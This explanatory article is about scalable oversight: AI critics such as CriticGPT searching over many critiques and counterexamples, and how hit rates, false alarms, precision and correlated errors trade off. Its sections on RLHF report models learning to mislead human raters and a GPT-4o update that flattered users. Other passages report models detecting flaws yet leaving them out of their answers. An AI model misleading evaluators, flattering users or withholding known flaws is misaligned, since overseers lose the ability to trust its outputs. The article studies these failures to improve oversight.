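# AI evaluators that search over many critiques and counterexamples

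## What it means for an evaluator to search for flaws

An AI evaluator judges whether an AI model's answer is sound. The evaluator may be a person, another model, or a person working with a model's help. Some evaluators read an answer once and report what they notice. Others search, which means they use extra computation to try many candidate objections to the same answer, or many test inputs, and then select among the results. This work is part of scalable oversight, the area of AI safety research that looks for ways to judge AI output when people can no longer judge it reliably on their own.

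### A bug that one reading can miss

A short program shows the difference between reading and searching. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used a task from an earlier study of insecure code: write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory /safedir. ChatGPT's answer, shortened here and with simpler names, amounts to this:

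```python
import os

def open_safely(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError("outside /safedir")
    return open(full, "r")
```

The function expands the path to its full form and checks that the result begins with "/safedir", but this doesn't guarantee that the file is in that folder. The path /safedir-old/passwords.txt also begins with "/safedir", so the function opens a file it should refuse.

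Suppose a reviewing model reads the program once and comments only that the function opens files just for reading, so a caller who needs to write cannot use it. The comment is true, but the task never mentioned writing, and the security hole goes unreported. A second sample from the same model may raise a different issue, because a language model picks each word partly at random. CriticGPT, the model that McAleese and colleagues trained to review code, did find the security hole. Its critique pointed out that users could get around the startswith() test with similarly named directories or with symlinks (files that point to other files), and suggested a function that compares whole folder names. That fix is only partial, since a symlink inside /safedir can still lead out of it unless the program resolves links first. The critique also objected to the read-only access and the error messages,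 and McAleese and colleagues note that it overstated the severity of these issues.

In this example, ChatGPT is the policy, the model whose answers are being judged. CriticGPT is the critic, a model that writes critiques, which are texts that claim one or more specific flaws in an answer. The evaluator is whoever judges the answer, with or without the critic's comments. A spurious flaw is a claimed flaw that does not exist. A nitpick is a real but trivial flaw, such as the comment on read-only access.

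### Why errors of evaluation matter for training

Companies train assistants such as ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several answers to the same request, and a separate reward model learns from these comparisons to predict which answers people will rate highly. Training then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score well with the reward model. RLHF assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) stated this assumption in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They noted that it fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer is no easier than finding it, but holds if the user also asks for an explanation.

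When raters approve a flawed answer, training makes similar answers more likely. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured the effect. People misjudged 31.3% of a model's programs before RLHF and 45.7% afterwards. On question answering, their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with a reward model made for the task, and from 40.8% to 48.2% with a general one. The answers won more approval without becoming more correct. A version of the model trained on a better reward misled people far less often when it was wrong, which suggests that faults in the reward caused much of the problem.

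A related problem occurred in a released product, GPT‑4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The company began to withdraw it three days after release. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI said the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, in a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.

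Better evaluation is worth a good deal of computation. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (McAleese et al., 2024) explains that OpenAI built CriticGPT because, as ChatGPT's mistakes become subtler, the people who compare its answers find them harder to spot. Leike and colleagues had already proposed a general scheme called recursive reward modeling, in which models from one round of training help the user evaluate the models of the next. McAleese and colleagues regard critiques as only the first step of that scheme.

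### Three forms of search

The simplest search samples many critiques of one answer and selects among them. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a critic to find flaws in short summaries of stories and articles. For each summary they drew eight critiques at a range of temperatures (the temperature sets how much chance enters into the choice of words), removed duplicates, sorted the rest by a score and showed the list to a human labeler. The score came from the model's own answer to the question whether the critique was valid and helpful:

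score = Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No])

In another experiment, they used a critique to guide a rewrite of the summary. They chose the critique by best-of-N, which means drawing N critiques and keeping the one that the scorer ranks highest. If that critique describes a persuasive but spurious flaw, all the real flaws are discarded, whereas a labeler who sees the whole list can still pick out a real flaw that scored badly.

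Sampling alone does not guarantee that any critique will address the line that matters, because a critic that writes freely may stop after two comments. Constrained decoding fixes part of a model's output in advance, and the model has to continue from there. CriticGPT's critiques consist of passages quoted from the code, each with a comment, so McAleese and colleagues added the mark that opens a quotation to the end of an unfinished critique. The model then had to quote another passage and say what was wrong with it. They repeated this over several rounds, using a reward model trained on people's ratings of critiques to choose which drafts to extend. In the path-checking program, a critic that first commented on read-only access might reach the startswith() line in a later round. The model still chose which passage to quote, but an evaluator who wanted a comment on every line could insert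 each line after the opening mark.

A critic that is forced to object will also object to sound code. Saunders and colleagues had the same problem because they required their model to critique even perfect answers. To limit it, they used one score to decide whether to request a critique and another to judge the critique afterwards.

An evaluator can also search for a counterexample, a specific input or case that shows the answer to be wrong and that anyone can check directly. The path /safedir-old/passwords.txt is one. Anyone can put a file there, run the function and see whether it opens, without having to weigh an argument about string comparison. Saunders and colleagues built a task with the same property from 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver must set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list is true. Each clause has three parts joined by "or". In one case, the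 model's answer set *a* and *f* to false and *g* to true, and the critique named the clause "not *g*, or *f*, or *a*". All three parts are false under that answer, so the answer fails. Checking this takes three look-ups, whereas finding a setting that satisfies the whole list may take a long search.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, studies a code-review system that labels each finding "verified" if code produced it and can reproduce it, or "raised" if it is only a model's reading of the work. Counterexamples allow an evaluator to move a finding from "raised" to "verified", but they need an agreed standard of correctness. Dong's test set held 110 defective programs, and three families of auditing models missed 57 of them in every reading. Two model raters later judged that for 44 of those 57, the task description had never settled the result that the hidden tests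 expected. Those judgments are tentative, since Dong added them after the fact and one rater was the model that had run the experiments. Still, running an input shows only what a program does, and an evaluator needs the specification to tell whether that is a flaw. An unsuccessful search also doesn't show that a program is free of flaws, because it covers only the inputs that someone tried.

### Counting hits and false alarms

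An evaluator that flags everything catches every flaw but is useless. Studies of search therefore need at least two numbers, one for the flaws the evaluator catches and one for its mistaken objections. They also need to specify whether they count single claims ("this line is wrong") or verdicts ("this answer is flawed"), since studies differ on this.

| Measure | For single claims | For verdicts |
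|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (recall) | Share of real flaws that the evaluator names | Share of flawed answers that the evaluator flags |
| False-alarm rate | No natural definition | Share of sound answers that the evaluator flags |
| Precision | Share of claimed flaws that are real | Share of flagged answers that are really flawed |

One cell of the table is empty because nobody can count the flaws that an answer does not have. Studies of critiques fill it with other measures. McAleese and colleagues had raters judge, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a critique contained at least one fake problem. This rating covers the whole critique, so a longer critique does worse even if each of its claims is just as reliable.

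Saunders and colleagues used separate terms for the levels, with "critiqueability" for whether an answer has flaws and "helpfulness" for whether a particular critique is valid and useful. Other terms can be confusing because their meanings vary between papers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* uses "false positive" for a wrong answer that a person accepts as correct, which lowers the hit rate. Dong uses it for a correct program that the auditor flags, which is a false alarm.

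An evaluator can correctly reject an answer for the wrong reason. In one of Dong's experiments, an auditing model read 25 false scientific results, each stated consistently in the report, the results file and the log. It flagged 23 of them, but gave a sound finding about the actual fault for only 21. The other two count as successes if the verdict only has to tell a training process that the answer was bad, but they wouldn't help a programmer who has to repair the work.

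The rule for turning claims into a verdict also matters, sometimes more than the choice of model. Dong's auditors grade each finding as blocking or advisory, and the main analysis flags a program only if at least one finding is blocking. Under that rule, eight readings by one of the stronger models flagged about 4% of the defective programs and 3.3% of the correct ones. In an exploratory analysis of the same readings, Dong counted findings of either grade, which raised those rates to 59.1% and 34.0%.

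Precision also depends on how common flawed answers are. The standard auditor in Dong's study caught 10.7% of the defective programs with one reading and 30.0% with eight, but the eight readings also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. In a test set of 110 defective and 150 correct programs, eight readings would therefore produce 33 justified flags and 24 false alarms, a precision of 58%. If only one program in ten were defective and both rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 17%, or roughly five false alarms for every defect caught. Precision measured on a test set with many defective programs is therefore a poor guide to precision in ordinary use.

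How many false alarms an evaluator can afford depends on who receives them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's automated code reviewer and give the value of showing a comment to a programmer as

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

where each C is a cost: the one that a real catch saves, the one of checking the comment, and the damage from a false alarm. They accept a lower hit rate in deployed review because programmers stop using a noisy tool. For automated checks during training they make the opposite choice and tolerate over-sensitive checks in order to catch as many errors as possible.

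### The question in dispute

Critics today often come from the same model as the policy. Saunders and colleagues trained one model on both tasks and expected that, as a critic, it would also know about any mistake it "knows about" as an author. Trębacz and colleagues report that the code generator and code reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding system, are one underlying model with different tasks, and they expect the two to improve in parallel. The critic may still not match the policy perfectly, since Saunders and colleagues also found signs that large models have knowledge of flaws that they leave out of their critiques.

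Even if a policy and its evaluator were equally capable, they could spend different amounts of effort. A policy may generate a hundred attempts at a problem and submit the one that looks best, while the evaluator checks that answer only once. McAleese and colleagues encountered this imbalance in competition programming, where they had to sample many times to get correct solutions to hard problems. Critiques of the resulting programs then failed to help people tell passing solutions from failing ones. They suspected that the difference in computation was the cause, but did little to test what a larger budget for the critic would have achieved. The dispute is about whether evaluators that also search can close this gap, and how many false alarms they would raise in doing so.

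One view is that search lets evaluators keep up with the policy, because an answer must be right throughout, so a critic needs to find only one error. A more sceptical view is that search finds many candidate flaws, but the evaluator is limited by its ability to tell real flaws from spurious ones. Others expect the policy's own search to keep the advantage, because choosing among many attempts favours the wrong answers whose flaws the evaluator is least likely to find.

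## The case that search lets evaluators keep up

People who expect evaluators to keep up with the policy argue that a critic needs to find only one error, and that the evaluator has to check only the place the critic points to. They also argue that a critic that comes from the same trained model as the policy should know whatever the policy knows. Search makes up for a critic that is merely unreliable, because a flaw it misses in one attempt may turn up in another.

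A small calculation shows how much search could add. If each critique has a probability p of naming a certain flaw, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of N critiques names it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each critique independently has a 5% chance of finding a flaw, eight critiques will find it 34% of the time and fifty will find it 92% of the time. Critiques from one model tend to resemble each other, so the real gains are smaller. More critiques don't help at all when the chance is zero, which happens when the critic doesn't know of the flaw or can't put it into words.

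### Why checking should be easier than answering

When Leike and colleagues call evaluation easier than production, they mean that it takes less effort or fewer insights. Their scheme of recursive reward modeling relies on evaluation being easier in every round. The user judges the first agent unaided, on a simple task. That agent then helps the user evaluate a second agent on a harder task, for instance by summarizing data or solving small parts of the evaluation. The agents may be copies of one model in different roles.

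One of their examples is an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper. Writing an excellent paper takes expertise and hard work, but reviewing one is often much easier. A helper can also take over parts of the review, such as checking that the text reports the results accurately. Jan Leike, the first author of the 2018 paper, argued in a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the helper's job is easier than the job it helps to judge, so people should find the helper easier to evaluate too.

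The scheme requires each helper's task to be simpler and narrower than the task of the agent under evaluation. The helpers must together cover every aspect of the result, because training could push an unchecked aspect in any direction. Leike and colleagues left open whether a helper's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next agent, or whether the process can correct itself, for example by training agents to look for such mistakes.

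They support the assumption with an analogy to complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. Some problems have the form ∃x φ(x), meaning that some answer x passes the check φ. An example is finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Known methods can take exponential time to find such a route, but checking a proposed route is quick. The class of problems with quick checks is NP, the class with quick solutions is P, and most computer scientists believe the two differ.

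With a critic, the problem can take a harder form, ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), where some answer x must pass the check against every objection y. In the path-checking program that CriticGPT reviewed, x is the function, y is a file path, and φ(x, y) is true if the function treats that path correctly. The user cannot try every path but can check one that the critic proposes.

Saunders and colleagues extended the analogy by comparing a person to a computer with limited time and a model to one with unlimited computation. A model that imitates human solutions can only solve problems that people can solve, which correspond to P. If people judge the model's solutions instead, training can reach problems in NP. With a trained critic, it can reach the next level, where the typical problem is to find an answer that has no recognizable critique, and people only have to recognize valid critiques. For the level after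 that, a model would have to critique the critiques.

The analogy leaves out how much computation search takes. A critic with unlimited computation finds a valid objection whenever one exists, but a real critic's computation is limited, and an objection can be as hard to find as an answer. For example, the obvious counterexample to the claim that a list of 3-SAT clauses has no solution is a solution, and finding one means solving the puzzle. The difference between P and NP also concerns the hardest instances of a problem, so it doesn't prove that checking a typical program or summary is easier than writing it. Saunders and colleagues accept that evaluation is not always easier. To judge a proposal for solving climate change, an evaluator may need answers to complex economic questions, which may require predictions about the effects of climate change.

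### An early test with one model in every role

Saunders and colleagues tested these ideas in 2022 on models they had fine-tuned with human examples and labels, without reinforcement learning. Each model learned to summarize what a text says about a topic, to critique and rewrite such summaries, and to predict whether a summary had flaws and whether a critique was valid and helpful.

In the main experiment, labelers listed as many flaws as they could in summaries of long passages. Some worked alone, and others also saw up to eight critiques from the largest model. The summaries came from the same model, from people writing honestly, and from people who planted a flaw that was hard to detect. Labelers who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They found a flaw in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for labelers working alone, and gave those summaries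 an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6.

Labelers who see many critiques might accept false ones. To test for this, the researchers asked the people who had planted the flaws to check what the labelers reported.

| Result on summaries with a planted flaw | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
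| Valid flaws reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Precision barely changed, which is good evidence that the labelers could filter the model's suggestions on this task. The figures imply that invalid reports still rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, because the total number of reports increased.

In an earlier experiment, labelers found 0.74 flaws per summary on their own, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight, taking about six minutes in each case. This is the study's most direct support for searching more widely, but it covers only two sizes of search, and most of the additional flaws in the main experiment were minor.

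The researchers had less success when labelers compared summaries, a task closer to RLHF. They treated the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the correct answer. Critiques by people measurably improved a single labeler's accuracy, but critiques by the model brought only small gains that could have been due to chance. There is therefore stronger evidence that model critiques help people list flaws than that they help people reach better verdicts.

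In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike called the study's 50% gain surprisingly strong, because the model was not superhuman and the task was not hard for people. The Alignment Forum post *ai written critiques help humans notice flaws*, whose author had worked with the OpenAI team, described the result as promising but not yet convincing evidence that the approach could align AI in practice. An easy task leaves little room for a critic to help, which supports Leike's view. But the labelers could check the critiques against a text they understood, which they may not be able to do with harder material.

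### Whether critics improve as fast as authors

A better model makes fewer obvious mistakes, so its critic has a harder job. Saunders and colleagues had five models of different ability critique their own summaries. The share of summaries in which labelers found no flaw was under 15% for the weakest models and over 30% for the best. The better models still wrote helpful critiques of their own summaries more often, even when the researchers counted only summaries in which a labeler had found a flaw.

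The result supports the claim that critics can keep up as models grow, but the researchers saw no strong reason to regard it as a fundamental trend. Results on their synthetic tasks, which included 3-SAT and addition, were less clear. They also didn't know whether the trend would hold if they trained both the author and the critic with reinforcement learning. An author trained against a critic has an incentive to produce flaws that the critic misses, whereas the models in this study were trained only to imitate people. Labelers also rated even the best critic's comments helpful much less often than those of human critics.

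### What selecting among critiques gains for its cost

The same study measured whether critiques selected by best-of-N lead to better rewrites of a summary. After each rewrite, the model used its flaw-prediction score to choose between the original and the new version.

With a single random critique, the large models did little better than when they were just told to improve the summary. They appeared to do better with critiques selected by best-of-N, and a larger N helped, though the results were noisy. Small models gained almost nothing from either method. The post *ai written critiques help humans notice flaws* reports a win rate of about 60% against the original summary with eight critiques, and describes this as too small to be decisive evidence of good critiques.

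The advantage is less clear once compute is taken into account. Selecting among critiques did about as well as writing eight new summaries and keeping the one the model expected to have the fewest flaws, which takes roughly as much compute. Generating eight direct rewrites and keeping the best appeared to work better still. Saunders and colleagues concluded that critiques may not be competitive for refinement when compute is held equal.

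This weakens the case for using critiques to improve answers automatically more than the case for using them in evaluation. A critique gives a person a claim to check, whereas a model that picks the best of eight rewrites by its own score gives them only another answer, with no explanation of what was wrong with the old one.

### What models can detect but do not state

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether their models pointed out every flaw that they could detect. They compared three abilities, generation (G), discrimination (D) and critique (C), by using each to choose a summary. For the main results they set N = 2, so there were two candidate summaries:

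- For G, they took one summary at random.
- For D, they took the summary that the model considered less likely to have flaws.
- For C, the model wrote one critique of each summary. A person judged whether each critique was valid and how severe the flaw was, and the summary with the less serious critique won.

Labelers then compared the chosen summary with a random one from the same model. G wins half of these comparisons by definition. Even a perfect judge cannot win all of them, because the random summary may be the one it chose. With two candidates, this happens half the time and counts as half a win. In the other half, the judge's choice is better and counts as a full win, so the maximum is ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 75%. With N candidates, the maximum is 1 − 1/(2N).

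The differences between these win rates are called the generator-discriminator-critique gaps. The GD gap, D minus G, shows whether the model can tell its better answers from its worse ones. The GC gap, C minus G, shows whether a person can do so by checking the model's critiques. The CD gap, D minus C, compares what the model can detect with what it can explain to a person.

The GD and GC gaps were positive except on tasks that the models could not do at all, so on this test the models' ability to critique answers kept up with their ability to write them. Saunders and colleagues regard a positive GC gap as important for training. If a model can produce good answers but cannot explain what is wrong with worse ones, people who rely on its critiques will not discourage the worse answers, and training may favor answers that merely look good.

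They did not catch up with the discriminators. On summaries, D beat C by about the same margin at every model size. D also did better on 3-SAT, while C did better on addition, reading-comprehension questions and, in an appendix, a word-sorting task. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) concluded that the models knew about some problems that they could not or did not put into words. "Know" here means only that the model's score tends to be higher for flawed answers.

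A high score doesn't always mean the model has located a flaw. Saunders and colleagues point out that a discriminator might recognize a labeler's writing style and guess that the summary is flawed because that labeler's summaries tend to be. The guess can be right even if the model has no specific flaw to point out to an evaluator. Part of the CD gap may therefore come from statistical hints that no critic could turn into a valid critique.

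The measurement has another bias, this time in favor of C. A person checks each critique before it counts, so the model can offer low-confidence objections. The person discards the wrong ones, and the right ones count toward C. C therefore includes a small search against the correct answer, which D lacks. The researchers suspected that this explains why C did better on the simple tasks. They expected the effect to be small for very large models, which should easily predict a person's verdict on a critique, but they also called it a real advantage of having a person in the loop. D stayed ahead on summaries despite this advantage, so a fair comparison would probably show a wider gap there.

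Other versions of the experiment searched over more critiques. Choosing the best of eight critiques by helpfulness score worked better than using one random critique, and letting the person read all eight worked better still. Both methods still seemed to fall short of D. When the helpfulness score replaced the person, using eight critiques instead of one brought no clear benefit.

The researchers also tested this automatic version on pairs of summaries, one honest and one deliberately misleading. The model generated N critiques of each summary and used the best helpfulness score to pick out the misleading one. Accuracy rose with N but leveled off below that of the direct flaw-prediction score, so a larger search with the same scorer would not have closed the gap. The helpfulness score may have favored nitpicks over serious flaws, and scoring critiques for severity might work better.

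### Which steps need words and which need recognition

The argument that evaluators can keep up relies on the claims that one flaw is enough and that the critic shares the policy's knowledge. Both claims concern only what the critic could find. For a person to benefit, the critic must also state the flaw, and the person must recognize that it is real. More search helps when the critic can state a flaw but rarely does. It cannot supply knowledge the critic lacks, and it gives the evaluator more claims to sort.

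Saunders and colleagues give a reason not to skip written critiques and train directly on the discriminator's score. If nobody knows about a common security vulnerability, people will label vulnerable programs as safe, and a discriminator trained on those labels will learn to pass them. A critic might still describe the vulnerability in a form that a person could check. Written critiques can therefore help people catch flaws they would miss on their own, provided that they recognize the flaw when they see it.

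#### Knowing about the flaw

*AudioProcessBench* (2026) casts doubt on the claim that a critic can use all of the policy's knowledge. It compared how well models find errors in their own reasoning about audio and in other models' reasoning. Only Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemma-3n-E4B did better on their own reasoning, and some of the best critics overall did substantially worse on theirs. When the same model serves as policy and critic, a misunderstanding that causes an error may also keep the critic from finding it. However, the models named in the benchmark's results are small, so the finding may not carry over to the strongest systems.

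Being good at solving problems also doesn't automatically make a model good at checking solutions. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) describes a remarkable mismatch between the two skills in frontier models not specially prepared for checking. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training models only to generate solutions improved their checking marginally and sometimes made it worse, while training them directly in self-verification made even small models much more accurate. These results undermine the idea that a policy-derived critic is good from the start, but they are less of a problem for the view that developers can train such a critic.

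A critic may also identify exactly what an answer contains and still not judge it to be flawed. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 22 models on replies to people in distress, including whether a reply did what a rubric required. The models defended leaving something out in 39.4% of cases about practical resources and 33.6% of cases about calming a situation. Sampling more critiques from such a model may not help much, because its standard for a good answer differs from the evaluator's.

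#### Stating the flaw

Newer models also leave some of the flaws they detect out of their answers. *RPCBench* (2026) gave models recommendation requests with faulty premises, and analyzed 31,172 responses from seven models that reason in writing before they answer. When a model's reasoning identified the faulty premise, the final answer omitted it 26.9% of the time. The rate varied from 12% to 73% across groups of errors. Unlike in the CD gap of 2022, the model had already put the problem into words, so an evaluator with access to the reasoning could recover these flaws without further search.

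Models also seem to detect some flaws that they never mention in their written reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that when researchers inserted mistakes into models' reasoning, the models sometimes reached the correct answer without mentioning any mistake. The researchers identified a pattern of internal activity associated with these recoveries, and could strengthen or weaken error detection by adjusting it. This suggests that developers may be able to draw on models' unexpressed ability to detect flaws by means other than sampling more text.

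Training a critic to give better verdicts doesn't necessarily teach it to explain them. *RefCritic* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment in which critics were fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples and tested on competition mathematics. The critics became much better at judging whether a solution was correct, but their feedback barely helped the solver improve. They typically pointed out where the error was without giving specific guidance on how to fix it. Correctly locating the error may still be enough for an evaluator who only needs to reject the answer.

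Many tests would miss this difference. *RealCritic* (2025) criticizes CriticBench, an earlier benchmark, for counting a critique as good whenever its verdict on the solution is correct, even if the stated reason is poor. Scores on such a benchmark measure something closer to D than to C.

#### Recognizing the flaw

Some of the newest evidence supports the claim that recognition is the easy part. In *DistressBench*, researchers gave models the criterion for each requirement they had failed to meet. Only 4.1% of the failures occurred because the model couldn't tell text that met the criterion from text that didn't. Even so, when the researchers gave a model back its own account of what was missing, its new reply met the requirement only 53.2% of the time. The models could apply a standard they were given, but an evaluator searching for flaws has to know which standard to apply.

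In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) built an evaluation method on the recognition step. Models set each other mathematics problems and try to refute the answers, and an answer counts as correct if no critic produces a specific objection that survives checking. A valid objection must include evidence, such as a counterexample to one step of a proof, that a checker can verify from a short part of the answer. People step in when the judging models disagree. The method doesn't certify the answer, since a stronger critic, or one with a larger budget, might still find an error.

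To test whether critiquing is easier than answering, Marro and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting, as the reference. Eight models answered between 15.7% and 98.9% of questions correctly, but agreed with the reference on 88% to 96% of critiques. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered the fewest questions correctly, agreed on 95.3% of critiques. They conclude that a checker doesn't need to be able to solve the problem itself.

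The figures support this less strongly than they appear to. For every model, the reported F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) is within about 0.001 of what it would be if all the agreements were on the same verdict. A model that always gave that verdict would therefore have scored about as well. The experiment provides little evidence that a weak model can reject a false critique, the skill an evaluator needs most when search produces many of them.

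Marro and colleagues also checked for errors the critics had missed by looking for pairs of contradictory answers that had both survived criticism, since at least one answer in each pair must be wrong. When they paired GPT-3.5 Turbo's surviving answers with those of any of the four strongest models, 9 of 62 pairs were contradictory. Among the four strongest models, the rate was at most 0.4%. The low rate fits the idea that strong critics miss few errors, but those four models also answered about 97% of the questions correctly or better, so there were few errors to find.

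Recognition can also fail because a false critique sounds convincing. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a case in which a solving model correctly answered 17 to a geometry problem about the number of distinct circles through sets of three points. A reviewing model cited the nine-point circle, a real theorem about triangles, to argue that the number must be smaller. The solving model accepted the critique and changed its answer to 7.

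## The case that search is limited by telling real flaws from false ones

More searching would not have saved the correct answer in the geometry example, because the solving model could not identify the objection as false. Sceptics accept that sampling more critiques makes it more likely that at least one is true. But someone still has to recognize the true one, and a larger sample also contains more false critiques.

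### How hits and false alarms grow together

Suppose an evaluator checks an answer n times, and each check either raises a critique or raises nothing. If the answer is flawed, a check raises a true critique with probability p. If the answer is sound, a check raises a false critique with probability q. The evaluator follows a pessimistic rule, which means that it rejects the answer if any check raises a critique. If the checks are independent, the earlier formula for repeated critiques gives the hit rate, and the same reasoning gives the false-alarm rate:

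hit rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n

false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If b is the share of answers that are flawed, then

precision = b × hit rate / (b × hit rate + (1 − b) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose 200 of every 1,000 answers are flawed (b = 0.2), and each check catches a flawed answer with probability p = 0.3 and wrongly flags a sound one with probability q = 0.05. One check catches 60 flawed answers and wrongly flags 40 sound ones. Eight checks catch 188 flawed answers but wrongly flag 269 sound ones. Going from one check to eight therefore raises the hit rate from 30% to 94% but lowers precision, the share of flagged answers that are flawed, from 60% to 41%.

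A validator can then judge whether each claimed flaw is real. If it passes 90% of true critiques and 10% of false ones, each check produces an accepted true critique with probability 0.27 and an accepted false one with probability 0.005.

| Number of checks | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | Hit rate with validator | False-alarm rate with validator | Precision with validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
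| 1 | 30% | 5% | 60% | 27% | 0.5% | 93% |
| 4 | 76% | 19% | 51% | 72% | 2% | 90% |
| 8 | 94% | 34% | 41% | 92% | 4% | 85% |
| 32 | Nearly 100% | 81% | 24% | Nearly 100% | 15% | 63% |

The validator causes the search to miss few real flaws, because a later check can raise a true critique again after the validator has wrongly rejected it. False critiques also get repeated chances to pass, so precision still falls as the search grows, but more slowly than without the validator. These numbers are invented to show the mechanism. Later experiments with CriticGPT and with repeated proof checking measure the real trade-off.

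Late checks are also less useful than early ones. After eight checks without a validator, about 542 of the 1,000 answers remain unflagged, and only about 12 of those are flawed. A ninth check would add three or four justified flags and about 27 false alarms. With the validator, it would add about four of each.

An evaluator without a validator could instead reject an answer only when at least two of the eight checks report a flaw. In the same example, this gives a hit rate of 74%, a false-alarm rate of 6% and a precision of 76%, which is much better than rejecting on a single reported flaw. But it works only if the checks' false reports about sound answers are independent of one another.

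### When checks share blind spots and mistakes

Checks by one model tend to succeed and fail on the same answers. Suppose the critic finds the flaw 60% of the time in half of the flawed answers and never finds it in the other half. A single check catches 30% of flawed answers overall, so a test with one check per answer would not reveal the difference between the two halves. Eight checks per answer catch 50%, rather than the 94% expected if every check had an independent 30% chance of finding the flaw, and a thousand checks catch no more than 50%.

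Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove the general result for a model that samples many solutions to a problem. They call the chance that at least one solution is correct "coverage". If θ is the model's success rate on a particular problem and s is its average success rate, then

coverage = 1 − E[(1 − θ)^n] ≤ 1 − (1 − s)^n

where E is the average over problems. The two sides are equal at n = 1. For more samples, they are equal only if every problem has the same success rate. Otherwise the extra attempts on easy problems are mostly wasted and cannot make up for the misses on hard ones. As n grows, coverage levels off at 1 − π₀, where π₀ is the share of problems that the model never solves.

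The shortfall can be large. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) notes that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a set of competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The measured success rates for each problem imply only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Progress can also be slow where the chance of success is small but not zero. Bay and Yearick show that, for one common family of difficulty distributions, the share of misses eventually shrinks in proportion to n^(−α), where n is the number of samples and a small α means that many problems are very hard. With α = 0.5, halving the share of misses takes four times as many samples. A critic would progress just as slowly if many flaws were very hard for it to find.

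False alarms also cluster. Suppose the critic objects 80% of the time to one sound answer in sixteen and never objects to the rest. One check has a false-alarm rate of 5%, as before, but eight checks raise it only to about 6%, rather than the 34% the independent formula predicts. Under the pessimistic rule, that formula therefore overstates both the damage from false alarms and the gain in hits.

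Clustering does more harm when the evaluator relies on a vote. If false alarms were independent, a majority of nine checks would wrongly flag only about 0.003% of sound answers. In the clustered example, the majority wrongly flags 6.1%, more than a single check does, because the critic makes the same mistake in most of its samples.

Bay and Yearick prove the corresponding result for solutions. A vote among many samples settles on the model's most common answer. If that answer is wrong but the model sometimes gives the right one, more samples make the vote more likely to fail, even as the chance that at least one sample is correct approaches 100%. They measured this gap on 500 mathematics problems, with 256 attempts per problem by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model. At least one attempt was correct on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct on only 45%, and the vote improved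 little after about 64 samples. Voting still beat a single attempt, which was right about 27% of the time, because the wrong answers often differed from one another.

Voting over many samples can be less accurate than a single attempt on hard problems. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared a vote over 64 samples with one sample for small models on difficult science questions. The vote lowered expected accuracy on most of the problems, and a pre-registered test on 151 held-out problems confirmed that rate. Neither the level of agreement among samples nor the model's uncertainty about its words predicted which problems voting would make worse.

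This may also apply to models that reason before answering. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that reasoning made models wrong less often but concentrated their errors on fewer wrong answers. The first effect should help voting and the second should hurt it, but the study does not claim that concentration causes a measurable loss from voting. None of the seven confidence-weighted voting methods it tested improved on a plain majority after correction for multiple comparisons.

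#### Why a fresh sample is not a fresh opinion

Bay and Yearick also compared five separate sampling sessions with the same small model. Each problem's success rate hardly changed between sessions, and the estimated correlation between attempts was 0.0007 after accounting for the problem's difficulty. The random part of each attempt was therefore close to independent. Repeated attempts at a hard problem fail together because the model has the same low chance of solving it each time, whatever the random seed.

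A different model might change it, though models also share mistakes. Bay and Yearick cite a study by Guneet Kohli of nine different judge models, whose errors had an average correlation of about 0.39. They measure the value of correlated votes as

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation. Nine judges with ρ = 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of such judges is worth more than 1/ρ, or about 2.6. This ceiling applies to the precision of an average. It doesn't limit the chance that at least one judge notices a flaw, so it says little about a search in which a single confirmed critique is enough.

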